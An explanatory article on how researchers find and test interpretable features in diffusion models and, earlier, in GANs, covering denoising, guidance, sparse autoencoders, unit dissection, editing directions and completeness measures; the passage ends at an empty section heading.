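# Explaining the internal features of diffusion models, and how complete the explanations are

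## What does a diffusion model compute, and what is a feature inside it?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and FLUX all work this way, and generate a picture from a text description called a prompt. They learned concepts such as dogs, red and oil paint from images and captions rather than from programmed definitions. What they learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, which a person can't interpret by reading them.

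To explain a diffusion model's network, researchers record its internal activity while an image forms. They look for patterns, called features, that represent things people can name, and test whether altering a pattern changes the image. Some features can be used for editing. For example, adding one to an image of a cat gives the cat's fur tiger stripes. It is harder to determine how much of the network's computation the known features explain together, and doing so requires a more precise account of what the network computes.

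### Learning to predict noise

The standard recipe goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) by Ho, Jain and Abbeel. Take a training image x₀, pick a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random, draw some random noise ε, and mix the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ is a fixed number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Under the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the image enters the mixture with a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and less than 0.01 at step 1,000, where practically only noise remains. The network receives the mixture and the number t, and outputs a guess at the noise, written ε_θ(xₜ, t). Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error of that guess:

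loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

The formula contains no labels for objects, colours or styles. But to guess the noise in a badly degraded photograph well, the network must have learned something about what photographs look like, since the noise is whatever remains once the image is accounted for. The network therefore learned whatever it represents about dogs because that helped with denoising. This is awkward for interpretability, because nobody put in a list of features that researchers could check their own list against.

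Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise at step 1,000. The network predicts the noise, the sampling procedure subtracts a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise, and the cycle repeats until t reaches 1. Each pass through the network is called a denoising step, or timestep. The network uses the same weights at all 1,000 steps and takes t as an extra input, so the same layers process both nearly pure noise and almost finished images. At any step, solving the mixing formula for x₀ gives the current estimate of the final image. When Ho and colleagues plotted these estimates over time, large-scale features appeared first and details last.

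Running the network a thousand times per image is slow. A later sampling method, denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), uses the same trained network but skips steps. It made good images 10 to 50 times faster, according to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026). DDIM can also leave out the fresh noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same image. Experimenters depend on this kind of repeatability because, with the randomness fixed, any difference between two images must come from something they changed.

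### Where the prompt comes in

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran diffusion on compressed images instead. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image to a small grid of numbers and a decoder that expands it again with little visible loss. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in the compressed grid, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels in one pass. A 256 × 256 colour image holds 196,608 numbers, while a typical compressed version, 32 × 32 with four channels, holds 4,096.

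The same work introduced the usual way of connecting the picture to a text. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the denoising network, layers of cross-attention then compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image positions, while the keys K and values V come from the prompt's tokens. For each image position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every token's key, divides the results by the square root of d, the number of entries in each query and key, and applies the softmax function to get positive weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted average of the value vectors for that position. With the prompt "a red dog on grass", a position on the dog's back might give most of its weight to "dog" and "red". Self-attention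 uses the same formula, but the keys and values also come from the image positions, so the positions exchange information with one another.

The U-Net, the older of the two denoising network designs discussed here, shrinks the grid in stages to a bottleneck and then enlarges it again. Side connections carry fine detail past the bottleneck. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes cross-attention layers at several resolutions, so the prompt can affect coarse layout and fine texture separately. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), from 2023, has 2.6 billion weights.

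The newer design is the diffusion transformer, or DiT. William Peebles and Saining Xie cut the noisy compressed image into patches and fed them as tokens to a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Shirvani reports that image quality improved steadily as the transformer used more computation. A DiT has no bottleneck, so there is no obvious place in it to apply a method that finds features at a U-Net's bottleneck.

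### Guidance, and models that need only a few steps

A model that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap remedy. During training they randomly replaced the condition (a class label, in their experiments) with an empty one, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each denoising step they ran the network both ways and combined the results:

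guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and w scales it. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 the sampler goes past that prediction in the prompt's direction. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses this convention; in Ho and Salimans's formula, w is one lower. As Ho and Salimans increased the guidance, individual images got better and the variety among them fell.

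Guidance also complicates experiments on features. If adding a feature shifts both predictions by the same amount δ, then δ cancels in the difference that w multiplies, and the guided prediction shifts by only δ, however large w is. If the feature is added only in the conditional pass, the shift is w × δ. If it is also subtracted in the unconditional pass, the shift is (2w − 1) × δ. Real networks are not this linear, but Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in SDXL in *One-Step is Enough*. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both passes had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding it to one pass and subtracting it from the other worked best.

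Much of the research on features avoids the problem by studying SDXL Turbo, a model that needs no guidance. It is a distilled model, trained to do in one to four steps what its parent model, SDXL, does in dozens. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The student network starts as a copy of a trained diffusion model and learns from two signals. One comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The other comes from the frozen parent model, whose denoised version of each output serves as a target.

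The student needed both the copied weights and the discriminator. Sauer and colleagues tested this on a smaller student using FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The student scored 20.6 when trained with both the discriminator and the parent's signal, but 315.6 with the parent's signal alone, which means the images were useless. Starting from random weights was almost as bad, at 293.6. The shared starting point gives some reason to expect SDXL Turbo and SDXL to have features in common, though the discriminator may well have changed what the student does with them.

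SDXL Turbo is an old model, and adversarial distillation has since spread to other image generators and to video, according to the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026). SDXL Turbo is convenient for interpretability because its single step produces one set of internal values to study, where SDXL produces dozens, and because its network divides naturally into a small number of blocks.

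### Activations, and features as directions

At every denoising step, each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each image position. In the SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues examined, the positions form a 16 × 16 grid, with 1,280 numbers at each. One block at one step yields 256 activations, or 327,680 numbers. For a 512 × 512 image, each position corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, although attention has already mixed in information from elsewhere in the image. Surkov and colleagues recorded what each block adds to its input, to isolate that block's contribution. They collected these vectors for 1.5 million prompts, giving 384 million per block. In FLUX, a diffusion transformer, the layer they studied has a 64 × 64 grid with 3,072 numbers at each position.

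Many neurons, meaning single entries of the vector, respond to several unrelated things, so we can't assume that one neuron stands for "dog". In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. The leading explanation is that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so the properties must share neurons.

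For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three properties by giving each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart, with "dog" at (1, 0), "red" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "oil painting" at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three properties, so no single label fits it. But we can still measure how much "dog" an activation contains by taking its dot product with the "dog" direction. If only "dog" is present, the result is 1. If only "red" is present, it is −0.5, which a threshold at zero discards. If both are present, the dot product with each of their directions is 0.5, half the correct value. The method therefore works well when few properties occur together, but gets worse when many do.

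This is why most of the research treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Experimenters turn a feature up or down by adding or subtracting a multiple of its vector from the activation. A single neuron also counts as a feature, because it corresponds to a direction along one axis. The usual tool for finding other directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of vectors.

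Researchers disagree about how badly neurons work as features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In the image model SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found that autoencoder features worked better than neurons for eight of nine kinds of edit, though the neurons were still useful.

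### What it means to say that a feature "is" a concept

Suppose a researcher calls some direction the pavilion feature. The label could carry any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim about a feature is that it is active when the concept is present. Surkov and colleagues ranked generated images by how active each feature was, and for feature 2648 in one block of SDXL Turbo, the top images showed pavilions. A ranking like this shows that strong activity goes with pavilions, but not whether every pavilion activates the feature.

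A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes the concept in the image. When Surkov and colleagues weakened or strengthened feature 2648, labelled "pavilion", the image did not change as expected. Changing feature 5005, which is in the same block and is active on the upper parts of tents, did have the expected effect. They suspect that features in this block often have little effect without the right features in other blocks. If so, "pavilion" may be a correct description of feature 2648 even if the feature can't be used on its own to control the image.

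A large enough push in almost any direction will change an image somehow, so a test of this claim has to show that the named concept changed and the rest of the image didn't. CLIP similarity, one of two common automatic scores, measures how well an image matches a text by comparing their vectors. The vectors come from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for texts, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

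LPIPS runs two images through a pretrained image-recognition network and measures how far apart their activations are. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean the images look more different.

Neither score is enough alone. Surkov and colleagues moved features from an image of a pig into an image of a bunny. Leaving the bunny untouched would have given a perfect LPIPS score, and replacing it with an unrelated pig would have given a high CLIP similarity to the pig prompt. They therefore plotted the two scores against each other and looked for edits that bring the image closer to the new prompt with only a small increase in LPIPS.

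The most ambitious claim is that the known features together account for what the network represents or outputs. One simple measure of this is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction from the features reproduces. A perfect score is 1, though there are stricter tests of completeness. In SDXL Turbo, explained variance rose when Surkov and colleagues gave the autoencoder more features in total, and when they let it use more features per activation. But the reconstruction was still incomplete, and the missing information could have affected their image edits. They therefore added a feature's vector directly to the original activation instead of rebuilding the activation from its features.

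## What did researchers find inside GANs, and how did they test it?

Researchers first tried many of these ideas on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. Between 2018 and 2022, they matched parts of GANs to objects, edited faces by moving along directions, and began to ask what their lists of features left out. GANs are easier to study than diffusion models, so this work is a useful standard for judging explanations of diffusion models.

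A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator like the one that helped to train SDXL Turbo. The two networks train against each other, and afterwards the generator works alone. It takes a latent vector z, usually 512 random numbers, and turns it into an image in a single pass:

x = G(z)

In a face generator, z determines the person's age, pose and expression all at once. Moving gradually from one latent vector to another also changes the face gradually. It is therefore natural to look for a direction n in the space of latent vectors that makes any face older, or makes it smile:

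edited image = G(z + αn)

The number α sets how far to move. Where to look is less obvious in a diffusion model, because the prompt enters separately and the network computes new activations at every denoising step.

### Matching units to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked inside the generator rather than at z. They studied Progressive GANs, each of which makes pictures of one type of scene, such as living rooms or churches. A "unit" is one channel of a layer's activations, with one number per image position, so it forms a coarse map of the picture. The later layers draw the image from that layer's output alone, so the output must contain information about every visible object. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether single units carry that information in a readable form.

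They enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image and kept the positions where the activation exceeded a threshold. They then ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with an object class, on the generated image. If M is the unit's mask and S is the set of pixels labelled "sofa", the match between them is the intersection over union:

IoU = E|M ∩ S| / E|M ∪ S|

Here E is an average over many generated images. If the two masks cover 60 pixels each and share 30, the IoU is 30/90, or about 0.33. Bau and colleagues show a table unit with an IoU of 0.34 and a sofa unit with 0.29 as good examples. Their minimum IoU for a match was only 0.05, which two 60-pixel masks reach by sharing six pixels. For their counts, they also required the mask to classify more than 75% of pixels correctly.

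In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas, so the network represented sofas with many units rather than a single one. The matches also changed with depth. The first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

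Bau and colleagues also asked people to describe what each of the 512 living-room units responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. The other 47 included a unit for the white stripes at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, which people recognised at once but the segmentation network had no class for. The 311 units without an agreed description may do nothing that people can name, or may do something recognisable only in combination with other units.

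### Switching units off and on

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree might not cause the tree. To test this, Bau and colleagues took a set of units U and set it to zero, then set it to a high constant k, the units' average activation where the object is present. They left all other units alone and let the remaining layers finish the image. The average causal effect of U on class c is the difference in how much of c appears:

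ACE(U → c) = E[s_c(image with U on)] − E[s_c(image with U off)]

Bau and colleagues divided the segmentation network's score for each class, s_c, by how often that class usually appears, so that they could compare rare objects with common ones.

Choosing U is hard because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, which set how strongly they intervened on it. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

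In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were switched off. Tables and chairs got smaller but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspected that the generator had learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene.

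Researchers also used this technique to repair images. By looking through examples for about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units in one layer that were active on ugly distortions. Switching these off lowered FID, the distance between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image 72.4% of the time. These figures come from images that strongly activated the faulty units, so they don't measure the improvement across all the images the generator makes.

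Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units, at the same strength, at different places in pictures of churches. A door often appeared on buildings, with a size, style and orientation that suited the wall, but nothing appeared in the sky or on trees. They traced the change through the network. It grew in the following layers and peaked at layer 12, but it affected the final layers much more near buildings than near trees or sky. They couldn't explain how the later layers suppressed it. Even the right units for "door" can therefore fail to produce one, because the result also depends on the other activations.

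### Finding directions with labels

To edit faces, most researchers went back to using the latent vector. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, a method that needs labelled examples, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scorers and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them to separate the two groups using only their latent vectors. The classifier finds a flat boundary through the 512-dimensional latent space, and the direction n at right angles to it is the editing direction.

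The boundaries classified held-out faces with clear scores correctly at least 95.6% of the time. On the whole collection, ambiguous faces included, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Moving along n changed the attribute smoothly, although the classifier was trained on only two categories. After a long enough move, the face no longer looked like the same person.

The directions also overlapped. The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. Shen and colleagues measured 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. Adding eyeglasses also made people older and more male, an effect called entanglement. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the method, reports nearly the same correlations in the real photographs used to train the generator, where older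 men wore glasses more often.

A side effect could be larger than the intended effect. In the longer account, the eyeglasses edit raised the predicted score for eyeglasses by 0.24, but it also raised the score for "male" by 0.37 and for age by 0.19. The age edit had a smaller effect on the eyeglasses score, raising it by only 0.08.

Shen and colleagues' remedy was to subtract from one direction the part that it shares with another:

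n_new = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

With n₁ for eyeglasses and n₂ for age, n_new is at right angles to the age direction, and moving along it in Progressive GAN added glasses with little ageing. The method failed in part of StyleGAN, a later design in which a small network first converts z into a second vector, w, and then feeds w to every layer of the generator. In the space of w vectors, called W, the age and eyeglasses directions were already almost at right angles, yet making people older still gave them glasses, because the age direction that the classifier found included eyeglasses. Two directions at right angles can therefore still have linked effects. Subtracting the eyeglasses direction changed almost nothing, because the two directions had almost no overlap to remove.

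### Finding directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can find only features that someone has a classifier for. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used no labels. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most. For StyleGAN, they sampled a million latent vectors, computed w for each, and ranked the directions in W by how much the w vectors varied along them. A person then moved along each direction, looked at how the images changed, and named the direction if the change was recognizable.

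In every model Härkönen and colleagues explored, roughly the first 20 components contained the large changes in viewpoint and shape, and later ones changed appearance and detail. Many components mixed several properties. One turned the head and also changed the gender, but applying it only to the first three layers turned the head with much less effect on gender. StyleGAN allows edits to individual layers because each layer receives its own copy of w.

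For faces, the first 100 of 512 components held 85% of the variance in w, and the first 200 held 92.5%. But a component with little variance can still control something people notice, and Härkönen and colleagues saw perceptible changes from the last 412. The first 100 components therefore don't necessarily cover 85% of the concepts. Explained variance in a diffusion model has the same weakness.

They also found that, as with the doors, the result of an edit depended on the starting image, and that the generator did not produce some combinations. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but did almost nothing to a child's face, and the lipstick edit had little or no effect on male faces. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, as in advertisements.

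Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced SeFa, a method that finds directions for editing images using only the generator's weights, without labels or samples. The generator first applies a linear step, y = Az + b, to its latent vector z. Adding αn to z therefore changes y by αAn, whatever z was, and the longer An is, the larger the change. So SeFa looks for the directions n of length 1 that make ‖An‖² as large as possible. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and a computer finds them in under a second.

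SeFa found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, for which InterFaceGAN had no classifiers, but it found none for eyeglasses. The closest candidate was its gender direction, which raised the "male" score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the eyeglasses score by 0.09. Shen and Zhou attribute this to glasses being a small variation, since SeFa ranks directions by size. Relying on labels limits the search to properties somebody thought of beforehand, while ranking by size puts small but obvious properties low on the list, where researchers may not look.

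Researchers have since moved on to diffusion models. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes GANSpace's directions as sometimes recognisable but often entangled. Its experiments instead use SliderSpace, a newer method that finds named controls in diffusion models.

### Completeness in the DCI scores

By 2020 researchers could look for directions in several spaces, and they wanted to know which was best. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) compared four of them in StyleGAN2, a revised StyleGAN. Z contains the original latent vectors and W contains the converted ones, and each vector has 512 numbers. W+ allows a different w for each of the 18 layers, for a total of 9,216 numbers. S, or StyleSpace, contains the 9,088 numbers that the generator computes from w to scale individual channels.

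They used the DCI scores, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018. Researchers calculate these scores by training simple models to predict attributes, such as "smiling", from the coordinates of a space, and checking which coordinates each prediction depends on.

- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate captures at most one attribute.
- Completeness is high if at most one coordinate controls each attribute.
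- Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

All three have a maximum of 1. Wu and colleagues got their attribute labels from 40 face classifiers. They kept 31 attributes for the first comparison and 25 for the second, because the others were too rare or too common in the generated images.

| Comparison | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
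| First | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Second | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

S did best in both comparisons. Its disentanglement score was 0.75 in the first and 0.63 in the second, although the generator was the same. The second comparison used fewer attributes and different, less natural images, so scores from the two shouldn't be compared.

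The 0.87 does not mean that researchers have found 87% of what the model represents. Suppose the faces from some generator differ in exactly four attributes: age, smile, eyeglasses and hair colour. One team has classifiers for only smile and eyeglasses, and finds that each depends on a single coordinate. A second team, working with another space, has classifiers for all four and finds that each depends on hundreds of coordinates.

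| | Attributes tested | Coordinates per attribute | DCI completeness | Share of attributes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | smile, eyeglasses | one | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Second team | all four | hundreds | low | 4 of 4 |

The first team gets a perfect score despite missing half of the attributes, while the second gets a poor score even though it missed none. This is possible because DCI completeness measures how neatly a space arranges the attributes on a given list, so an attribute that isn't on the list can't lower the score.

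Wu and colleagues also looked for single channels in S that control an attribute, by comparing faces that have the attribute with the average face. They found at least one such channel for 16 of 26 attributes, including grey hair, lipstick and smiling. They found none for "young", although wrinkles, eyeglasses and grey hair each had channels. Age, as people understand it, seems to be spread over several channels in S. The search missed some channels. It found none for arched eyebrows, but a second method, which looks for channels whose effect stays within one region of the face, did find one.

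That second method identified 1,871 channels with a local effect among the 6,048 that act on the face model's feature maps, compared with 913 of 5,952 for cars and 421 of 5,376 for bedrooms. Wu and colleagues judged only some of even the most localised channels to be meaningful. For example, 19 of the top 20 for eyebrows were meaningful, but only 6 of the top 20 for eyes. In all three models, most channels still had no label after the search.

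### Looking for what is missing

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, asked about a different kind of gap. They wanted to know which objects appear in the training photographs but not in the generator's pictures. They segmented 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images and counted the pixels of each of 336 object classes. To summarise the difference in one number, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

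FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

Here μ is the list of average pixel counts and Σ is the covariance of the counts, with g marking generated images and t marking training images. For bedrooms, the older model WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN came fairly close to the real proportions. Its images still had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

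Low counts could mean that a generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognise them. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs of people and fences and looked for the closest images that Progressive GAN could make. Searching for the best z didn't work well in a network of 15 layers, and a poor result might only have meant that the search had failed. So they split the generator in two and searched for the best input to its later layers. Those layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't reproduce a fence, the whole generator can't either. The search was more than 99% accurate on images that the GAN itself had made, which the later layers can reproduce exactly. With the photographs, large human figures and the parallel lines of fences were missing from the reconstructions altogether, rather than badly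 drawn.

These gaps are in the model rather than in explanations of it. If a church generator never draws large human figures, a list of its features may be complete without one for them. A complete list of a model's features can therefore leave out much of what is in its training data.

Researchers would like to know the total number of things a model can vary, so they can compare it with the number they have named. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) came closest to this. Choi and colleagues started from one latent vector z and computed the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how w changes when each entry of z changes slightly. Its singular values measure how much w changes along different directions. In StyleGAN2 these values fall off quickly, and the 150th is about 0.005 times the largest. Choi and colleagues discarded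 the smallest values and used a series of statistical tests to decide which of the rest stood out from noise. The number that remained is the local dimension, which they interpret as the number of possible variations around the image generated from z.

At one face, Choi and colleagues found a local dimension of 44 out of a possible 512. Moving along those 44 directions changed gender, skin colour, age and other visible properties, while moving along directions ranked much lower made only minor differences. They treat the local dimension as an upper bound on the number of meaningful edits, since some directions may not correspond to anything people would name.

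The bound of 44 depends on where Choi and colleagues set the cut-off for small values. Lower cut-offs gave higher counts, and with no cut-off the estimate rose above 200. Because the method ranks directions by size, it could also discard a small but nameable property, as SeFa did with eyeglasses. The count also applies to only one image at a time. The important directions around a child's face may differ from those around an old man's, so the whole model may have far more than 44 kinds of variation.

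## Do diffusion models have editing directions like those of GANs?

Researchers edit a GAN's image by adding a direction to the latent vector that determines the whole picture. A diffusion model has no obvious such vector, but since 2022 researchers have found directions in diffusion models that make a face smile, age it, or turn a church into a temple. Many of these work only for one type of picture, for part of the denoising process, or for images similar to the one they came from.

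The starting noise is the closest counterpart to a GAN's latent vector. With DDIM sampling, the noise determines the final image, and moving gradually from one noise image to another changes the picture smoothly. But in a model that works directly on pixels, the noise is as large as the picture, and adjusting it to match a description tends to distort the result. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) considers other candidates, including the representation of the prompt, the compressed image and the network's internal activations. The internal activations are grids of vectors rather than single vectors, and *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out that each timestep has a different latent space.

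### Learning a shift at the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for editing directions at the bottleneck of the U-Net and named the activations there h-space. In their models, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 32,768 numbers per denoising step. No skip connection feeds into it directly. When they shifted activations in other layers instead, the six earliest layers hardly changed the image, the two next to the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and later layers produced severe artifacts.

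To make a face smile, they needed a shift Δh to add to the bottleneck activations. They used CLIP to define the goal. Let ΔT be the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and let ΔI be the difference between its vectors for the edited and original images. Training then minimises

loss = λ₁ · (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ₂ · |edited image − original image|

The first term shrinks as the image changes in the way the words describe, and the second discourages other changes. At each denoising step, the images in this formula are the current estimates of the final picture.

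Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to produce the shift Δh from the bottleneck activation and the step number, keeping the diffusion model's own weights fixed. Training on 1,000 images took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. The network produces a slightly different shift for every image, so they had to show separately that a single direction would also work.

### Why they shifted only one term

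Each DDIM step estimates the finished image and then puts back slightly less noise than before:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ) / √ᾱₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ

Pₜ is the estimated image and Dₜ is the noise added back. The predicted noise ε_θ appears in both with opposite signs, so if an edit changes the prediction by Δε, most of the change cancels. For example, if ᾱₜ is 0.50 and ᾱₜ₋₁ is 0.51, the change contributes −0.714 · Δε through the estimated image and +0.700 · Δε through the noise, leaving −0.014 · Δε.

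Kwon and colleagues therefore used the shifted prediction in Pₜ and the original one in Dₜ, which they called the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It requires two passes through the U-Net at each edited step. To add a smile, they applied the shift from step 1,000 to about step 513, because the later steps mostly add fine detail. Changing a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait needed a longer interval, down to step 321.

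Editing does not require the asymmetry. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, added their shifts to both terms and got very similar edits after adjusting the strength. The cancellation argument applies to one step at a time, and small remainders can add up over hundreds of steps if they all point the same way. Classifier-free guidance also changes the predicted noise in both terms, and it has a large effect on images. Kwon and colleagues had illustrated the cancellation by adding random noise to both terms, which is a weaker test than adding a learned direction.

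### Testing the claimed properties

Kwon and colleagues claimed that h-space behaves much like a GAN's latent space. They tested this mainly by showing example images:

- **Same effect on different images.** They optimised a smile shift on one face and applied it to others, which also smiled. The equivalent shift to the predicted noise distorted the other faces. Averaging the shifts from 20 images gave almost the same edits as using each image's own shift.
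- **Strength.** Multiplying the smile shift by a larger number gave a bigger smile. Negative multiples reduced the smile, although training had used only positive ones.
- **Addition.** Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" combined all three changes in one face.
- **Robustness.** Random shifts as large as the smile shift left pictures realistic, with small changes. Random shifts of the predicted noise ruined them.
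- **Consistency over time.** Using one average shift at every edited step worked nearly as well as a different shift at each step, apart from small differences in details such as hair.

In a user study, 80 people compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each edit. Participants preferred Asyrp in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary facial expressions, 63.1% for edits that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Pixar characters, and 76.8% for churches. These figures don't measure whether the strength of an edit scales evenly or how often a shift fails on a new image.

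Each model had also been trained on only one type of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. When Kwon and colleagues tried a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, they could still edit images, but h-space was not neatly divided by object class. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different representations, so the researchers had to collect similar images before learning a shift. A shift's having the same effect on different images therefore depended on the images being fairly alike.

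Haas and colleagues found another limit when they swapped all the bottleneck activations between two generated faces, while keeping the starting noise and the noise added during sampling fixed. Properties such as gender switched, but the backgrounds did not. The U-Net's side connections carry information around the bottleneck, so h-space doesn't determine the whole image, and even a complete list of its directions would leave part of the image unexplained.

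### Finding directions without captions

Haas and colleagues showed that several methods from GAN research work in h-space without the caption that Kwon and colleagues needed for every edit. They generated many faces with a model trained on celebrity photographs, recorded the bottleneck activations, and applied principal component analysis at each denoising step. They then joined the components of the same rank from all the steps to make each editing direction. Some of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes, and lengthening them degraded the image, so the size of the change to the activations doesn't alone explain the edits.

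The principal components mostly changed the whole face. To find local edits, such as closing the eyes, Haas and colleagues asked which small changes to the bottleneck most affect the predicted noise for a particular image. The answer comes from the Jacobian

J = ∂ε_θ / ∂h

whose entries give the effect of each bottleneck number on each output number. The best directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalues. SeFa does the same calculation with a GAN's first weight matrix, which is the same for every image, whereas this Jacobian changes with the image and the step. For a 256 × 256 model it would have about 6.4 billion entries. Haas and colleagues avoided storing it by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by JᵀJ, which automatic differentiation can do directly.

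This method found directions that open and close the mouth or eyes and raise the eyebrows. Restricting the calculation to a marked region gave edits for that region. Although each direction came from a single face, it had similar effects on the other faces shown.

When the faces are labelled, an even simpler method is to average the bottleneck activations of faces with an attribute and subtract the average for faces without it. A few labelled examples were enough to find a smile direction in h-space, while finding a comparable direction in the starting noise took more than 200.

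Like GAN directions, these were entangled. Haas and colleagues tried InterFaceGAN's remedy, subtracting from a direction the parts it shares with the others, and scored the edited images with CLIP. The table gives the change in each score for two of their five edits.

| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original direction | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
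| Glasses, after subtraction | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original direction | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after subtraction | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses direction affected age and gender about twice as much as it affected glasses. Subtraction fixed most of that, and each of the five edits then changed its intended attribute more than any other. But the glasses edit now affected the hat score almost as much as the glasses score, and the age edit still affected glasses nearly as much as before. Some of this might come from CLIP, which may itself associate glasses with age.

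In models trained on churches and bedrooms, the label-free directions changed the images in various ways, but the changes were harder to interpret than those in models trained on faces. Photographs in face datasets usually have the eyes and mouth in about the same place, while churches and bedrooms vary much more in layout.

### How directions change between images and steps

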